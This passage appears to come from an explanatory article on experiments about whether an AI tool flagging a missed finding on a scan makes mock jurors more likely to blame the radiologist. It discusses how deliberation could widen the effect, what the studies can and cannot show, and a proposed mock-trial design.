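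Deliberation alone could turn the 22-percentage-point difference between individuals in the *Nature Health* experiment into a much larger difference between verdicts. Suppose a court drew 12 jurors at random from people like the participants. If 74.7% of such people side with the patient, he would start with a majority in about 94% of juries. If 52.9% do, he would start with a majority in about 47%, and another 22% of juries would be evenly split. These starting majorities matter because the side that leads on the first vote usually wins. Expert witnesses could instead shrink the difference, for example by explaining how often the software raises false alarms.

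The experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. Participants were randomly assigned a version of the case, so the radiologist's second reading very likely made them more lenient. The penalty for contradicting a correct flag also appeared in two medical cases. But the same research group ran both radiology experiments and reused the brain bleed story. Nobody knows whether a second reading also makes people more lenient when the AI misses the abnormality too. The results matter less in England, where judges decide medical negligence claims without a jury.

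Filmed mock trials would be a better test. Groups of jurors could watch expert witnesses for both sides, deliberate and reach a verdict. Some groups would hear that an AI had flagged the scan, and others that a human colleague had. If both warnings raised the rate of verdicts against the radiologist equally, telling jurors that AI makes mistakes would address only part of the problem.
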